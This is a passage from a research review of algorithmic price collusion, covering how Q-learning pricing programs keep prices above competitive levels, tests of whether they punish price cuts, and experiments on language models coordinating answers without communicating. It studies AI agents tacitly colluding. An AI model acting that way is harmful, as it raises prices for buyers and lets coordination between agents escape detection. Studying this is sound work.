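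Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price even if the follower's policy is unsophisticated, provided it earns at least as much as random pricing would. The constants in their proofs are small, but their numerical results support a figure of at least $2/e$, the same 0.74. They also proved that the two algorithms can form a Nash equilibrium if the learner meets a stricter standard, under which it could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. Neither firm would then do better by switching algorithms, so a failure to optimise cannot explain the high price.

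The result depends on the asymmetry between the sellers. When both use common no-regret algorithms that favour whichever prices have earned most so far, prices converge to the competitive level in the simplest version of the model. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that high prices cannot last if both sellers meet the stricter standard, so a regulator who checked both would catch the follower. The follower fails that standard in the simplified case because it sells nothing when it charges 1, while a price just below the learner's would have won the sale.

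However, that check holds the learner's prices fixed. If the follower charged 0.95 every time, the learner would soon move to 0.94 and take all the sales. The follower does better with its scattered prices only because of how the learner would respond to anything else. The outcome is therefore strategic coordination, even though it involves no punishment, as the learner would undercut only because doing so is profitable.

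## Simulation: what happens after a forced price cut

High prices can arise with or without retaliation, so the price two programs settle on is not enough to tell whether they retaliate. To test for retaliation, Calvano and colleagues in 2020 trained pairs of Q-learners until their behaviour stopped changing, forced one program to cut its price, and recorded what both did next. Much of the evidence that pricing programs learn to punish each other comes from this experiment, but critics have disputed nearly every step from the price pattern to that conclusion.

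### Training the pairs

The two sellers had the same unit cost, quality and $\mu$ as the sellers in Lee's market. Each earned 0.22 per period at the competitive price of 1.47 and 0.34 at the monopoly price of 1.93. Each program chose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and could see only the previous period's two prices. Its starting estimates were calculated for a rival that priced at random, and its random exploration faded out over time. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 possible states for 100,000 periods, which took between about 400,000 periods and several million.

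Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. The profit-based collusion index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90. For the combination they examined most closely, the index averaged 0.85, and a program tried each price in each state about 20 times through random exploration alone. Both sellers settled on constant prices in 64 percent of those sessions, though on the same price in only 28 percent. In the other 36 percent, prices cycled, usually with a period of two.

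They also checked whether each program could have earned more, by holding the rival's learned rule fixed and comparing the program's reply with the most profitable one. In about half the sessions, both programs were playing a best reply at the prices they actually charged, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. On average, a program lost only 0.2 percent of its discounted profit by replying imperfectly.

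A loss of only 0.2 percent is by itself strong evidence that the rivals respond to price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78. If the rival never responded, a seller could charge 1.62 in every period and earn 0.355 instead of 0.323. Staying at 1.78 would therefore lose it about 9 percent, far more than 0.2 percent.

### Forcing one cut

In the *impulse-response test*, the experimenters set one program's price for a single period and then let both programs follow their learned rules. Calvano and colleagues usually choose the price that would earn that program the most in that period if its rival kept its old price.

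When a pair has settled at 1.78, a cut to 1.62 raises the cutter's profit from 0.323 to 0.355. In the next period, the rival drops its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.55, and the cutter lowers its own price to about the same level and earns only about 0.25. The cutter's loss in that period is more than twice its gain from the cut, and prices usually take five to seven periods to recover. From this starting price, a forced cut lowered the cutter's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. Across all starting prices, cuts lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. The pattern was similar when the experimenters held the price down for five periods.

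Calvano and colleagues gave several reasons for calling this punishment. After a small cut, both sellers price below the cut before recovering, whereas prices that were just drifting back to their earlier level would start rising at once. The seller that made the cut also lowers its own price in the second period, although its rival's last price was still high, as if it anticipated the response. And across the combinations of learning parameters, profits were higher where the price drops were harsher (a correlation of 0.76).

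The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rival's price after a cut ended up between about 1.5 and 1.6 for most starting prices, so pairs that began higher had further to fall. The overshooting does rule out a smooth drift, but a Q-learner's rule need not be smooth, because its table has separate entries for every pair of past prices. When Calvano and colleagues averaged the rules of pairs that had settled at 1.78, the result was a high price after both programs had charged 1.78 and much lower prices otherwise. With such a rule, any departure from 1.78 sets off a price war. The war makes cuts unprofitable, but the price pattern alone can't establish that this is why the programs keep their prices high.

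### Removing memory and patience

If high prices depend on retaliation, they should fall when the programs have no memory of past prices or give little weight to future profits. In the 2020 experiment, prices fell in both cases. The profit index dropped from above 0.80 to 0.19 without memory, and to 0.16 with a discount factor of 0.35. Rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would by itself give an index of about 0.12.

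In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues ran both tests in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2. Among programs without memory, those that explored at random almost always reached 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those that explored through optimistic starting values settled on much higher prices. The same difference appeared among programs with memory but almost no patience. Forced cuts led to punishment among patient programs that had explored at random, but not among programs with optimistic starting values that lacked memory or patience.

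Programs with optimistic starting values can still learn to punish. In one variant of the 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues used patient programs that had memory, high starting values and no random exploration. The profit index reached 0.98, and forced price cuts lost money in 95 percent of sessions.

Lowering the discount factor and removing memory both change more than retaliation. Once a Q-learner's estimates have settled, new profit has a relative weight of $\alpha(1-\delta)$, so lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to zero makes new profit count 20 times as much. Removing memory shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15, which makes a profitable price cut much easier to find. Prices may then fall because the programs no longer fail to find such cuts through exploration. Calvano and colleagues shortened exploration to keep the number of trials per entry the same. They also set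 the discount factor to zero, reasoning that this makes no difference without memory. That is true for a perfectly rational seller, but Xu and Zhao's memoryless Q-learners charged high prices at a discount factor of 0.95 and low prices at zero.

*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) reports the opposite result, that a memoryless version of the 2020 experiment still produces supracompetitive prices. Lambin's explanation is that programs form their estimates while their rivals are also experimenting, and the errors persist after exploration ends. This process would produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, without one causing the other. The choice of discount factor may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, since Lambin finds the effect in myopic programs too. If Lambin is right, high prices do not require punishment. Punishment could still sustain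 them in programs with memory, as it may in the trading simulations of Dou and colleagues, where removing the previous price eliminated the excess profit.

The memory test must also remove a program's record of its own prices. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, programs can learn "self-punishment schemes", so checking whether they respond to competitors' past prices may miss collusion. Some recent evidence does support the role of incentives. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that Q-learners tended to cooperate less than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, particularly when cooperation was risky or incentives could not sustain it.

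### Similar profits, different mechanisms

The variations on the 2020 experiment suggest that both sides may be right about different cases. Calvano and colleagues repeated the forced cut in each of them:

| Variation | Profit index | Rival's price drop after the cut | Sessions in which the cut lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, one period of memory | 0.85 | 13% | 94% |
| Four sellers, one period of memory | 0.56 | 8% | 90% |
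| Two sellers, two periods of memory | 0.57 | 3% | 44% |
| Two sellers, with a third entering and leaving at random | 0.58 | 0.6% | 43% |

The market with four sellers and the one with two periods of memory make a good comparison because each program's table has about 760,000 entries in both, and the profit index is almost the same. A forced cut nearly always lost money with four sellers, but with the longer memory it was profitable in more than half the sessions. In those sessions, the threat of a price war could not have kept the seller from making that cut. The programs had probably explored too little of a very large table.

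But more exploration does not always lower prices. With three sellers, Calvano and colleagues prolonged exploration and lowered the learning rate to match. The profit index rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and the share of sessions in which the price cut lost money rose slightly, from 88 to 91 percent. Prices should have fallen if exploration failure had been the main reason they were high.

### Price wars after price rises

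Rivals usually have no reason to punish a seller that raises its price alone. If two sellers both charge 1.78 and one raises its price to 1.93, that seller's profit falls from 0.32 to 0.26 and its rival's rises to 0.40. A rival that responded with a price war would give up that extra profit to deter a move that was already unprofitable.

Yet Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars. Programs could even settle on outcomes that were worse for both sellers than competition, and still penalise departures from them. Price wars after a forced price change are therefore not limited to programs that have learned to keep prices high.

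Calvano and colleagues replied that punishing price rises is consistent with genuine collusion, since grim trigger also punishes any departure from the agreed price, upward or downward. In the 2020 experiment, the programs responded more mildly to rises than to large cuts. The reply is correct about deterrence, because a rule that punishes every change still makes cuts unprofitable. But economists choose grim trigger for its simplicity, whereas these programs learned by trial and error, and Calvano and colleagues admit it is "puzzling" that such learning leads programs to punish higher prices. One possible explanation is that the programs learned to set a low price in most unfamiliar situations, which happens to deter cuts.

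### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that a price war followed by recovery does not imply a collusive equilibrium. They reduced the market to two prices, the competitive price (low) and the monopoly price (high), and constructed a pair of rules that gives the same pattern:

| Previous period | Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges |
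|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Only seller 1 low | Low | Low |
| Only seller 2 low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

The simulation forces seller 1 to charge the low price once. Seller 1 earns 0.37 instead of 0.34 in that period. In the next period, both sellers charge the low price and earn 0.22 each, and then both return to the high price. The cut lowers seller 1's discounted profit at any discount factor above 0.27. But the pair is not in equilibrium, because seller 1 never responds to a cut by seller 2, so seller 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.37 in every period.

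In this example, seller 1 is deterred from cutting its price, but seller 2 is missing a profitable opportunity to cut. Also testing a forced cut by seller 2 would reveal this, because seller 1 would not react and the cut would be profitable. The best-reply calculation would reveal it too, because seller 2 gives up about 8 percent of its possible profit. Average losses in the 2020 experiment were 0.2 percent, so such lopsided pairs cannot have been common there. Den Boer and colleagues also point out that the experiment's published price paths are averages, which could hide sessions with different patterns. They recommend defining a reward-punishment scheme formally, counting the sessions that meet the definition, and testing permanent price changes as well as brief cuts.

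Den Boer and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners in the two-price market, and 41 percent of the pairs learned *win-stay lose-shift*, which charges the high price after both sellers charged the same price and the low price after they differed. Another 2.4 percent learned grim trigger, and 3.6 percent always charged the low price. The remaining 53 percent reached no equilibrium, although many of them charged high prices. Some of them may still have had no profitable price cut to make, because the equilibrium test required a best reply in every state, including those a pair never reaches. The 50 percent figure from 2020 covers only the prices the programs charged.

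Their simulations also provide some of the better evidence that Q-learners respond to incentives. Retaliation cannot deter a seller whose rival mostly prices at random, so win-stay lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once exploration falls below about 29 percent. Pairs of Q-learners began to adopt it at about that point, after roughly 12,300 periods. When den Boer and colleagues reduced exploration more slowly, the share of pairs that learned win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger rose from 1 percent to 55 percent. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise found that the most successful Q-learners in another simplified market learned win-stay lose-shift.

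### Timescale and the shared algorithm

The programs take so long to learn these strategies that their owners might gain nothing from them. With a discount factor of 0.95, den Boer and colleagues calculate that profit earned after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1 percent to a firm's discounted total. During those periods, a Q-learner in the 2020 experiment chooses almost every price at random, so its profit depends on which prices the designer allows. Random pricing earns about 0.28 per period over the range from 1.43 to 1.97, which is more than the competitive profit of 0.22, but only 0.17 over a range centred on the competitive price.

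Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the timescale as an open problem. They noted that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train programs in simulation before using them. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that simulation would help much, because a firm has to learn about demand from real buyers.

They also question why both firms would choose Q-learning. A firm facing a Q-learner could instead use Exp3, a standard algorithm that picks prices at random but favours those that have earned more. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each scored 0.49 on an index of discounted profit. When one firm switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26. However, this comparison covers only about the first 84,500 periods, and by the end the Q-learner was still choosing prices at random 71 percent of the time. The result shows that a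 firm using Q-learning loses profit while the algorithm learns, but it does not show that a fully trained Q-learner fails to punish a price cut.

The two programs do not need identical settings to keep profits high. When Calvano and colleagues gave them different learning rates or exploration schedules, the profit index stayed between 0.77 and 0.82. But both were still Q-learners that began training at the same moment. In the 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues argue that so much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement. These are good reasons to doubt that the experiment predicts what real firms will do, but they do not explain why a trained pair keeps its prices high.

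### What one forced cut can establish

When experimenters switch learning off before forcing a price cut, any reaction must come from rules the programs have already learned. This rules out the kind of price war A and B had in the prisoner's dilemma, where each new payoff changed the players' estimates. With no memory and with learning off, B would not have reacted to A's defection.

If the forced cut loses money, this shows only that this particular cut was unprofitable for that seller, given the behaviour that followed. Some of the loss may come from the seller's own learned rule, which also charges a low price in the next period. To rule out a profitable longer plan, experimenters need to calculate each seller's best reply to its rival's rule over many periods.

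Even a complete calculation of this kind describes only the rules the programs have after training. It can show that retaliation is enough to deter every otherwise profitable departure from the high price, but not that the programs reached that price because of retaliation, or that the price would fall if retaliation became impossible. Testing those claims requires retraining the programs under different conditions, which has the same complications as the memory and patience tests.

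A profitable cut is easier to interpret. If a seller gains from a forced cut even after its rival responds, the possibility of that response cannot explain why a well-informed seller would hold its price. The seller's program has either not learned the value of the cut or learned the wrong value.

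## Simulation: testing trained policies with learning switched off

A forced price cut shows how a trained pair reacts to one disturbance. With learning off, experimenters can examine the pair almost completely, because each program's decision rule is a list of 225 entries, giving its next price after each combination of last prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined 1,024 pairs of Q-learners this way in the market of Calvano and colleagues. After two million periods of training, the price-based collusion index averaged 0.67, and a forced one-period cut set off the familiar price war and recovery in nearly every pair. They concluded from further tests on the same frozen policies that the programs had not learned to punish, though some of these tests support that conclusion much better than others.

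### Looking for a punishment rule

If the programs punished only price cuts, a forced price rise should not start a price war. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program up to the monopoly price, its rival's price fell from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and it fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin found the same thing, and the same reply applies to both results, because a rule that punishes every departure, up or down, also deters cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the reaction alone does not rule out punishment.

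Each program then faced a scripted rival that did punish undercutting, using a grim trigger rule. Both sellers started at a high price, so the script had nothing to punish yet. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 programs (77 percent) undercut the script, which triggered permanent low prices, and they never went back to the high price. A program that held its price to avoid retaliation might be expected to hold it here too. Against nine scripted rivals, some of which never punished, the price index averaged only 0.155.

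The programs do not adjust to the kind of rival they face because a frozen program cannot. It responds to the script exactly as it would to its old partner after the same prices. The starting price matters too, because it can make a program with a real punishment rule fail this test. Suppose a program and its old partner had settled at 1.70 and 1.85, and the program charges a low price after any other pair of prices. If the test starts with both sellers at 1.78, the program will immediately charge the low price and set off the script's punishment.

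Reading the decision rules directly is easiest when there are few actions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program that remembers one round needs only one action for each of that round's four possible outcomes, so there are 16 possible rules. Kasberger and colleagues could therefore classify every program. Those that always trained with the same partner learned rules including tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, win-stay lose-shift, and a previously undocumented rule that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two programs with this last rule alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection.

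With 225 entries and 15 prices, there are about $10^{264}$ possible rules, too many to check one by one, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for a pattern. They held each program's own last price at its settled level and listed the price it would charge after each possible rival price. They then compared this list with the static best responses, the prices that earn the most in a single period. The rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 when they have the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.

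However, we should also expect a low correlation if an algorithm punishes price cuts. The static best response rises steadily with the rival's price, whereas a trigger rule sets a high price after the agreed price and a low one after any other. If the agreed price were 1.78, the tenth of the 15 prices, a perfect trigger rule would have a correlation of only about 0.12 with the static best response. The full tables are better evidence. Their entries away from the settled prices look like random noise, with no bands or thresholds, so training does not seem to have produced a general rule for responding to price cuts. Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same irregularity in 2020, but still interpreted the price drops as punishment.

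The irregularity does not come from the table's format, because the table can hold a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand in the same 225 entries. The first charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. The second does the same, but also checks its own last price and keeps charging the competitive price forever once it has started. When a scripted rival undercut for five periods, the first rule punished for exactly five periods and the second never stopped. This doesn't establish that Q-learning could have found a punishment rule in two million periods.

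### Where every state leads

Two frozen programs always respond to the same pair of prices in the same way, so each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state. Every path through these states eventually settles at one pair of prices or in a repeating cycle, either of which is called an *attractor*. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a single attractor that every state led to. These programs would return to their usual prices after any disturbance, including one that no rule was meant to punish.

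To see how much of this came from training, they filled tables with random values and ran the same forced cut. Random pairs returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70.4 percent of trials, taking about 14 periods. Trained pairs did so in 99.2 percent of trials, taking about 5 periods, and settled at higher prices. Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of strategic coordination, because most random pairs also recover.

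Calvano and colleagues had also mapped the states in 2020 and found that in 92 percent of sessions, every state led back to the usual prices. They took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation after a punishment, even when both had departed from it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take it as a sign that nothing is being punished, because the pair returns to the usual prices whatever caused the departure.

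The map doesn't show which of these readings is correct. Suppose two sellers both play win-stay lose-shift in a market with a high and a low price. After one cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price. All four states lead to the joint high price, so the pair has a single attractor, but the period of low profit is still a punishment that can deter a cut. Two grim trigger sellers have two attractors, because every state except the joint high price leads to permanent low prices. A single attractor at the joint high price therefore indicates that the pair returns to high prices after a cut. Whether the punishment also deters cuts depends on how much profit a seller loses before prices recover.

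### The best plan against a fixed partner

Profit is therefore the more direct test. Once the partner's rule is fixed, a seller can work out the consequences of any sequence of prices. Let $f(s)$ be the price the partner charges after state $s$. The most that a seller can earn from state $s$ onwards, in discounted profit, satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{p}\left[\pi\big(p,f(s)\big)+\delta\,V\big(p,f(s)\big)\right]$$

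The first term is this period's profit, and the second is the value of the state that the two new prices create. *Dynamic programming* solves the equation by starting with any guess for the 225 values, applying the formula to all of them, and repeating until they stop changing. With $\delta=0.95$, each round shrinks the largest error by at least 5 percent. The prices that achieve the maximum make up the best plan.

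Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated their average gain of 17.5 percent by comparing the value of this plan with what each program earned under its own rule. The one-period cut, which lost money in 92 percent of pairs, raised discounted profit by 0.035 at first and then lowered it by 0.208 on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs already had a best reply to their partner, and both programs had one in only one pair. By comparison, a seller at 1.78 would gain about 10 percent by permanently undercutting a partner that never reacted. The partners' reactions seem to have given little protection against a seller that knew them in advance.

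A single price cut can lose money partly because of the prices the cutter's own rule sets afterwards. In an extreme case from *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Matteo Courthoud trained Q-learners in a market where buyers were more sensitive to price than in the 2020 experiment. Each learner could see only its own last price, so it could not retaliate against a rival's cut. Prices still ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one, and a forced cut lowered the cutter's later profits because its own rule followed the cut with an even lower price before returning to the old one.

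A small example shows why such self-punishment can last. Two sellers with no costs each charge 10 and split the sale of one unit per period, so each earns 5. One of them cuts its price to 9, takes the whole market and earns 9. Its own rule then makes it charge 2, then 3, then 10 again. It earns 9, 2 and 3 over the first three periods, a total of 14, which is less than the 15 it would have earned by staying at 10. Charging 9 in all three periods would have earned it 27. The program could discover this by chance only if it experimented in at least two periods in a row, which almost never happens once exploration has become rare.

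The 17.5 percent figure appears to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that their programs lost only 0.2 percent by replying imperfectly and concluded that there was little scope for exploiting a trained program "no matter how smart the opponent is". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 2020 calculation as covering only single price changes, made in states the pair actually visits and followed by a return to the program's own rule. If they are right, the two results are compatible, because a plan that moves away from the usual prices and stays away can be profitable even when no single change of this kind is. The 0.2 percent figure would then also be weaker evidence of retaliation, since the program's own later prices could account for part of the loss from a departure.

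Less thorough training explains some of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed time, and the experimenters reset the market to a random state every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs without resets until their behaviour stabilised, as in the 2020 experiment. A one-period cut lost money in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4 percent on average. Five pairs are too few to tell how far even longer training would narrow the gap.

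### Whether a missed best reply rules out strategy

People would fail an exact best-response test too. A manager may keep prices high for fear of a price war without ever working out the sequence of prices that would exploit the competitor's habits. We would still say fear of a price war kept prices high. People can also fail the test with the scripted punisher, even when the punishment is simple and effective.

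Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let laboratory participants use a frozen Q-learner that had learned win-stay lose-shift. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and buyers would pay up to 4. The program charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and 1 otherwise. Undercutting its price of 4 by charging 3 earned 180 instead of 120 in that round, but 30 instead of 120 in the next. This was worthwhile only for someone who valued the next round at less than two-thirds of the current one, and each round had a 95 percent chance of being followed by another. Participants still undercut the program repeatedly. By the last of five games, prices were lower in the groups that could use the program than in the group that could not.

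A fairer comparison is with what a learner of the same ability could find. Courthoud took pairs that had settled on high prices, froze one program, and restarted the other's exploration. The retrained program found a more profitable rule, both when sellers saw only their own prices and when they saw each other's. When the frozen rival always charged the competitive price, retraining found nothing better. A program could therefore learn to exploit a high-priced rival without exact calculation, by exploring while the rival stayed the same. In the original training, both programs had explored at the same time and stopped at the same time. For these pairs, exploration failure explains the high prices better than deterrence does.

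Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also blame exploration. As exploration fades, the programs visit only a few states around their usual prices, and the rest of the table keeps early, unreliable values. They predicted that a finer price grid would spread the same exploration over more states and weaken coordination. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. The 2020 experiment with three sellers also had less exploration of each state and a lower index. The decline is smaller when training lasts longer. Calvano and colleagues, who trained each pair until it was stable, still measured a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices.

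Courthoud proposes retraining as a test for collusion, but it would miss collusion in which a rival's rule makes every departure unprofitable. The retrained program would find nothing better, just as it would against a competitive rival. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found such rules in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, where they calculated exact best responses to 1,000 policies learned by Q-learners. When there were only four possible prices, the policies fell into three distinct groups. Some priced competitively. Others kept prices high with their training partner but lost out to an opponent that played a best response. Against the rest, the best response was to keep prices high.

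The retraining result is therefore informative only together with the price. When the price is high, a profitable departure points to a missed opportunity, and the lack of one points to deterrence. The coarseness of the price grid may matter, since the clearest punishment rules come from settings with two, four or six possible actions, while the noisy tables come from a grid of 15. Luo and colleagues also report finding no credible threats. Credibility matters if a seller can reconsider, but a frozen policy carries out its punishment however much profit it loses.

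A regulator could not easily order a firm to retrain its program while all its rivals kept theirs fixed. Courthoud's alternative needs only one firm's records. For each combination of past prices and chosen price, it takes the most recent profit and the state that followed, then uses them to compute the best pricing rule. In the market of the 2020 experiment, the resulting rule priced more competitively than the original but did not earn significantly more. Courthoud attributes this to overfitting, since each estimate came from a single observation. The method also found no better rule against a rival that always charged the competitive price.

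### Rematching with strangers

None of the tests on a pair's own prices can show whether each program has a strategy of its own or the two depend on each other's peculiarities. *Rematching* addresses this by pairing a trained program with a partner it did not train with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made 2,000 random matches between frozen programs from different training runs, and the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

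Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found a similar collapse with 20 possible prices. Pairs of programs reached profit indices between 0.70 and 0.87 during training, but after rematching with learning off, profits averaged close to the competitive level and did not recover however long the programs played. When the new partner had a different unit cost from the old one, the index was 72 percent lower than in training.

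They call the cause *overfitting*, which means learning that fits the training examples too closely to work on new ones. Here, each program overfits to its training partner. They illustrate this with two pairs whose training differed only in the random numbers used. Both pairs settled on the same high price, but one returned to it from every state and the other ended up elsewhere from some states. When they combined a program from each pair, the new pair had several possible end points, and none was the price both programs had charged before.

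Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning use the same procedure, often under the name *cross-play*. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, arranged the results in a *joint policy correlation matrix*. Each row stands for the first player from one training run, and each column for the second player from one run. The diagonal therefore holds the scores of partners that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of strangers. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average elsewhere, the proportional loss from meeting a stranger is

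$$R=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

This is about 0.80 for the price index of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Lanctot and colleagues measured a loss of 34.2 percent in a small laser tag game, even though all the agents had trained under identical conditions. They saw no such loss in two other games, presumably because the players did not need to coordinate.

A large loss means that the joint outcome depended on the partner, but the partners may still have had a strategy. Drivers who keep to the left follow a real convention, and it fails when one of them meets a driver who keeps to the right. Trigger rules built around different prices can clash in the same way. Suppose the sellers in one pair have agreed on a price of 1.78 and those in another pair on 1.85. Each seller charges its agreed price after both sellers have charged it, or after both have charged the competitive price of 1.47. Otherwise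 it charges 1.47. If one seller from each pair is matched with the other, they charge 1.78 and 1.85, both treat this as a departure, and both drop to 1.47. They then return to 1.78 and 1.85, and the cycle repeats. The price index falls from an average of about 0.76 in the original pairs to 0.38, even though both sellers have a working punishment rule.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether different target prices explained the collapse by matching programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price. The index was still only 0.138, so different target prices do not explain it. Two frozen programs that share a constant price would stay at that price if the test started there. The index was low because they averaged over all 225 starting states, and from most of these the newly matched programs did not reach the shared price. That result is consistent with noisy, untrained entries,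 but also with two genuine conventions that differ on what to charge during a punishment or how to end one.

High prices that survive rematching are not good evidence of retaliation either. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let programs see only their own last price, as Courthoud did, the programs still learned high prices in markets with higher costs. They charged almost the same prices with new partners as with the training partner. These programs cannot retaliate, because their rules don't depend on anything a rival does. A program can therefore pass the rematching test without responding to its partner at all, and a program that does punish may fail the test because its rule is tuned to one partner.

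Changing how programs train before rematching them helps show why they depend on a particular partner. Kasberger and colleagues rotated partners during training in the prisoner's dilemma. With larger groups of partners, programs commonly learned grim trigger, which they had rarely learned with a fixed partner, and they stopped learning to cooperate only after joint defection. Lanctot and colleagues likewise cut the loss from rematching in laser tag to 5.5 percent by training agents against a mixture of other policies. Dependence on one partner therefore comes partly from training with only one, and Q-learning can produce punishment rules that are not tied to a particular opponent.

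### Rematching while the programs keep learning

A firm would probably let its program keep learning in the market. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs in 2020, they switched off random exploration but left learning on. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again to somewhat below its original level. The programs settled in less than a tenth of the time their first training took. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw high profits return when they switched learning back on, but considered the process too slow to be practical.

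Luo and colleagues found that recovery can be quicker. They let firms choose both a trained policy and how fast it would keep learning, then evaluated play over 10,000 periods, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. With equal costs, the profit index was about 0.5 to 0.7 in the combinations of choices from which neither firm would gain by switching. The index rose above 0.8 when the two programs had trained together, and those programs hardly changed their rules after deployment. Luo and colleagues suggest that an investigator could treat high prices with so little adaptation as a possible sign of prior coordination. When one firm had lower costs, it did better to price competitively, and high prices largely disappeared.

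*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* reached a less worrying result for programs that start without training. Two designers each chose one of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, and profits counted from the first of 40,000 periods. The game between the designers had a single equilibrium, in which prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Much of the difference probably comes from pretraining. Luo and colleagues assumed firms could train a policy in advance at no cost, so their programs entered the market with rules that already supported high prices.

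### Deep reinforcement learning

The laser tag agents are the closest equivalent among deep reinforcement learners, which use a neural network in place of a table. They show that dependence on a training partner is not limited to Q-tables, but laser tag involves no pricing or cartel punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested no deep agents, and their map of the states would not carry over directly, because a network can respond to a continuous range of prices and a long history. Experimenters can still force prices up or down, substitute scripted rivals, rematch the agents and retrain one of them alone. With a network, though, retraining gives only a minimum for what an agent could earn by departing from its trained policy. If the retrained agent finds nothing better, its partner may be deterring every departure, or the agent may not have searched well enough.

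## Experiments on language models that agree without communicating

Q-learners from different training runs usually could not keep prices high together. Language models can give the same answer as agents they have never encountered, because many are copies of the same model or were trained on similar text. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of coordination unless we know how often they would agree without coordinating.

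### How often independent choices match

Suppose that a model choosing among three options picks one of them 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Two copies that answer separately agree with a probability equal to the sum of the squared shares:

$$\sum_k p_k^2=0.8^2+0.1^2+0.1^2=0.66$$

The copies agreed 66 percent of the time because they share a default, and neither had any information about the other. If they chose uniformly at random, they would agree 33 percent of the time, so someone who compared the two figures might mistake the shared default for coordination. A model that always gave its most likely answer would agree with its copy every time, much as every Gemini seller in Lee's market opened at the same price.

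For two different models with shares $p_k$ and $q_k$, the probability of agreement is $\sum_k p_kq_k$. If the second model favored a different option, choosing it 80 percent of the time, the two would agree only 17 percent of the time, less than under uniform choice. The right baseline therefore depends on what each model tends to choose, not just on the number of options.

### Picking, matching and differing

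In a 1994 experiment with people, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden separated habit from coordination by asking some participants simply to answer questions and others to give the same answers as an unseen partner. People can often match a stranger by choosing a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone, such as the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris. Agreement among participants who simply answered shows how far their habits overlap, so only the additional agreement among those trying to match is evidence of coordination.

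In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used this design with 301 people and 16 language models. They asked 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, and added a condition that rewarded partners for giving *different* answers. Each model answered each question 50 times per condition, with no memory of its other answers. The table gives average agreement rates.

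| Partners | Picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of the same model matched each other far more often than people did, but most of that agreement was already there when they were only picking an answer, without trying to match. Trying to match raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people, so being identical increased the models' default agreement but not their response to the task.

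Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest matching score, 92 percent. It also agreed with its copies 92 percent of the time when picking and 93 percent when it was supposed to differ, so its matching score reflects a shared default. Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted to the task. Its copies agreed 61 percent of the time when picking, 85 percent when matching, and 12 percent when differing.

The comparison with picking is flawed because the prompts for matching and differing also told the models to think thoroughly, and extra reasoning could change the answers whatever the goal. The gap between matching and differing is cleaner evidence, since those two prompts differed only in which outcome earned the reward. Matching also changed which answers the models gave, not just how consistently they gave them. When asked to name a positive number, they answered "1" 78.8 percent of the time when matching, compared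 with only 5.8 percent when picking.

Even so, the models seem to have used little information about their partners. Telling them that the partner was an identical copy or a person changed their written reasoning but had little effect on average agreement. They may have chosen answers that would stand out to anyone.

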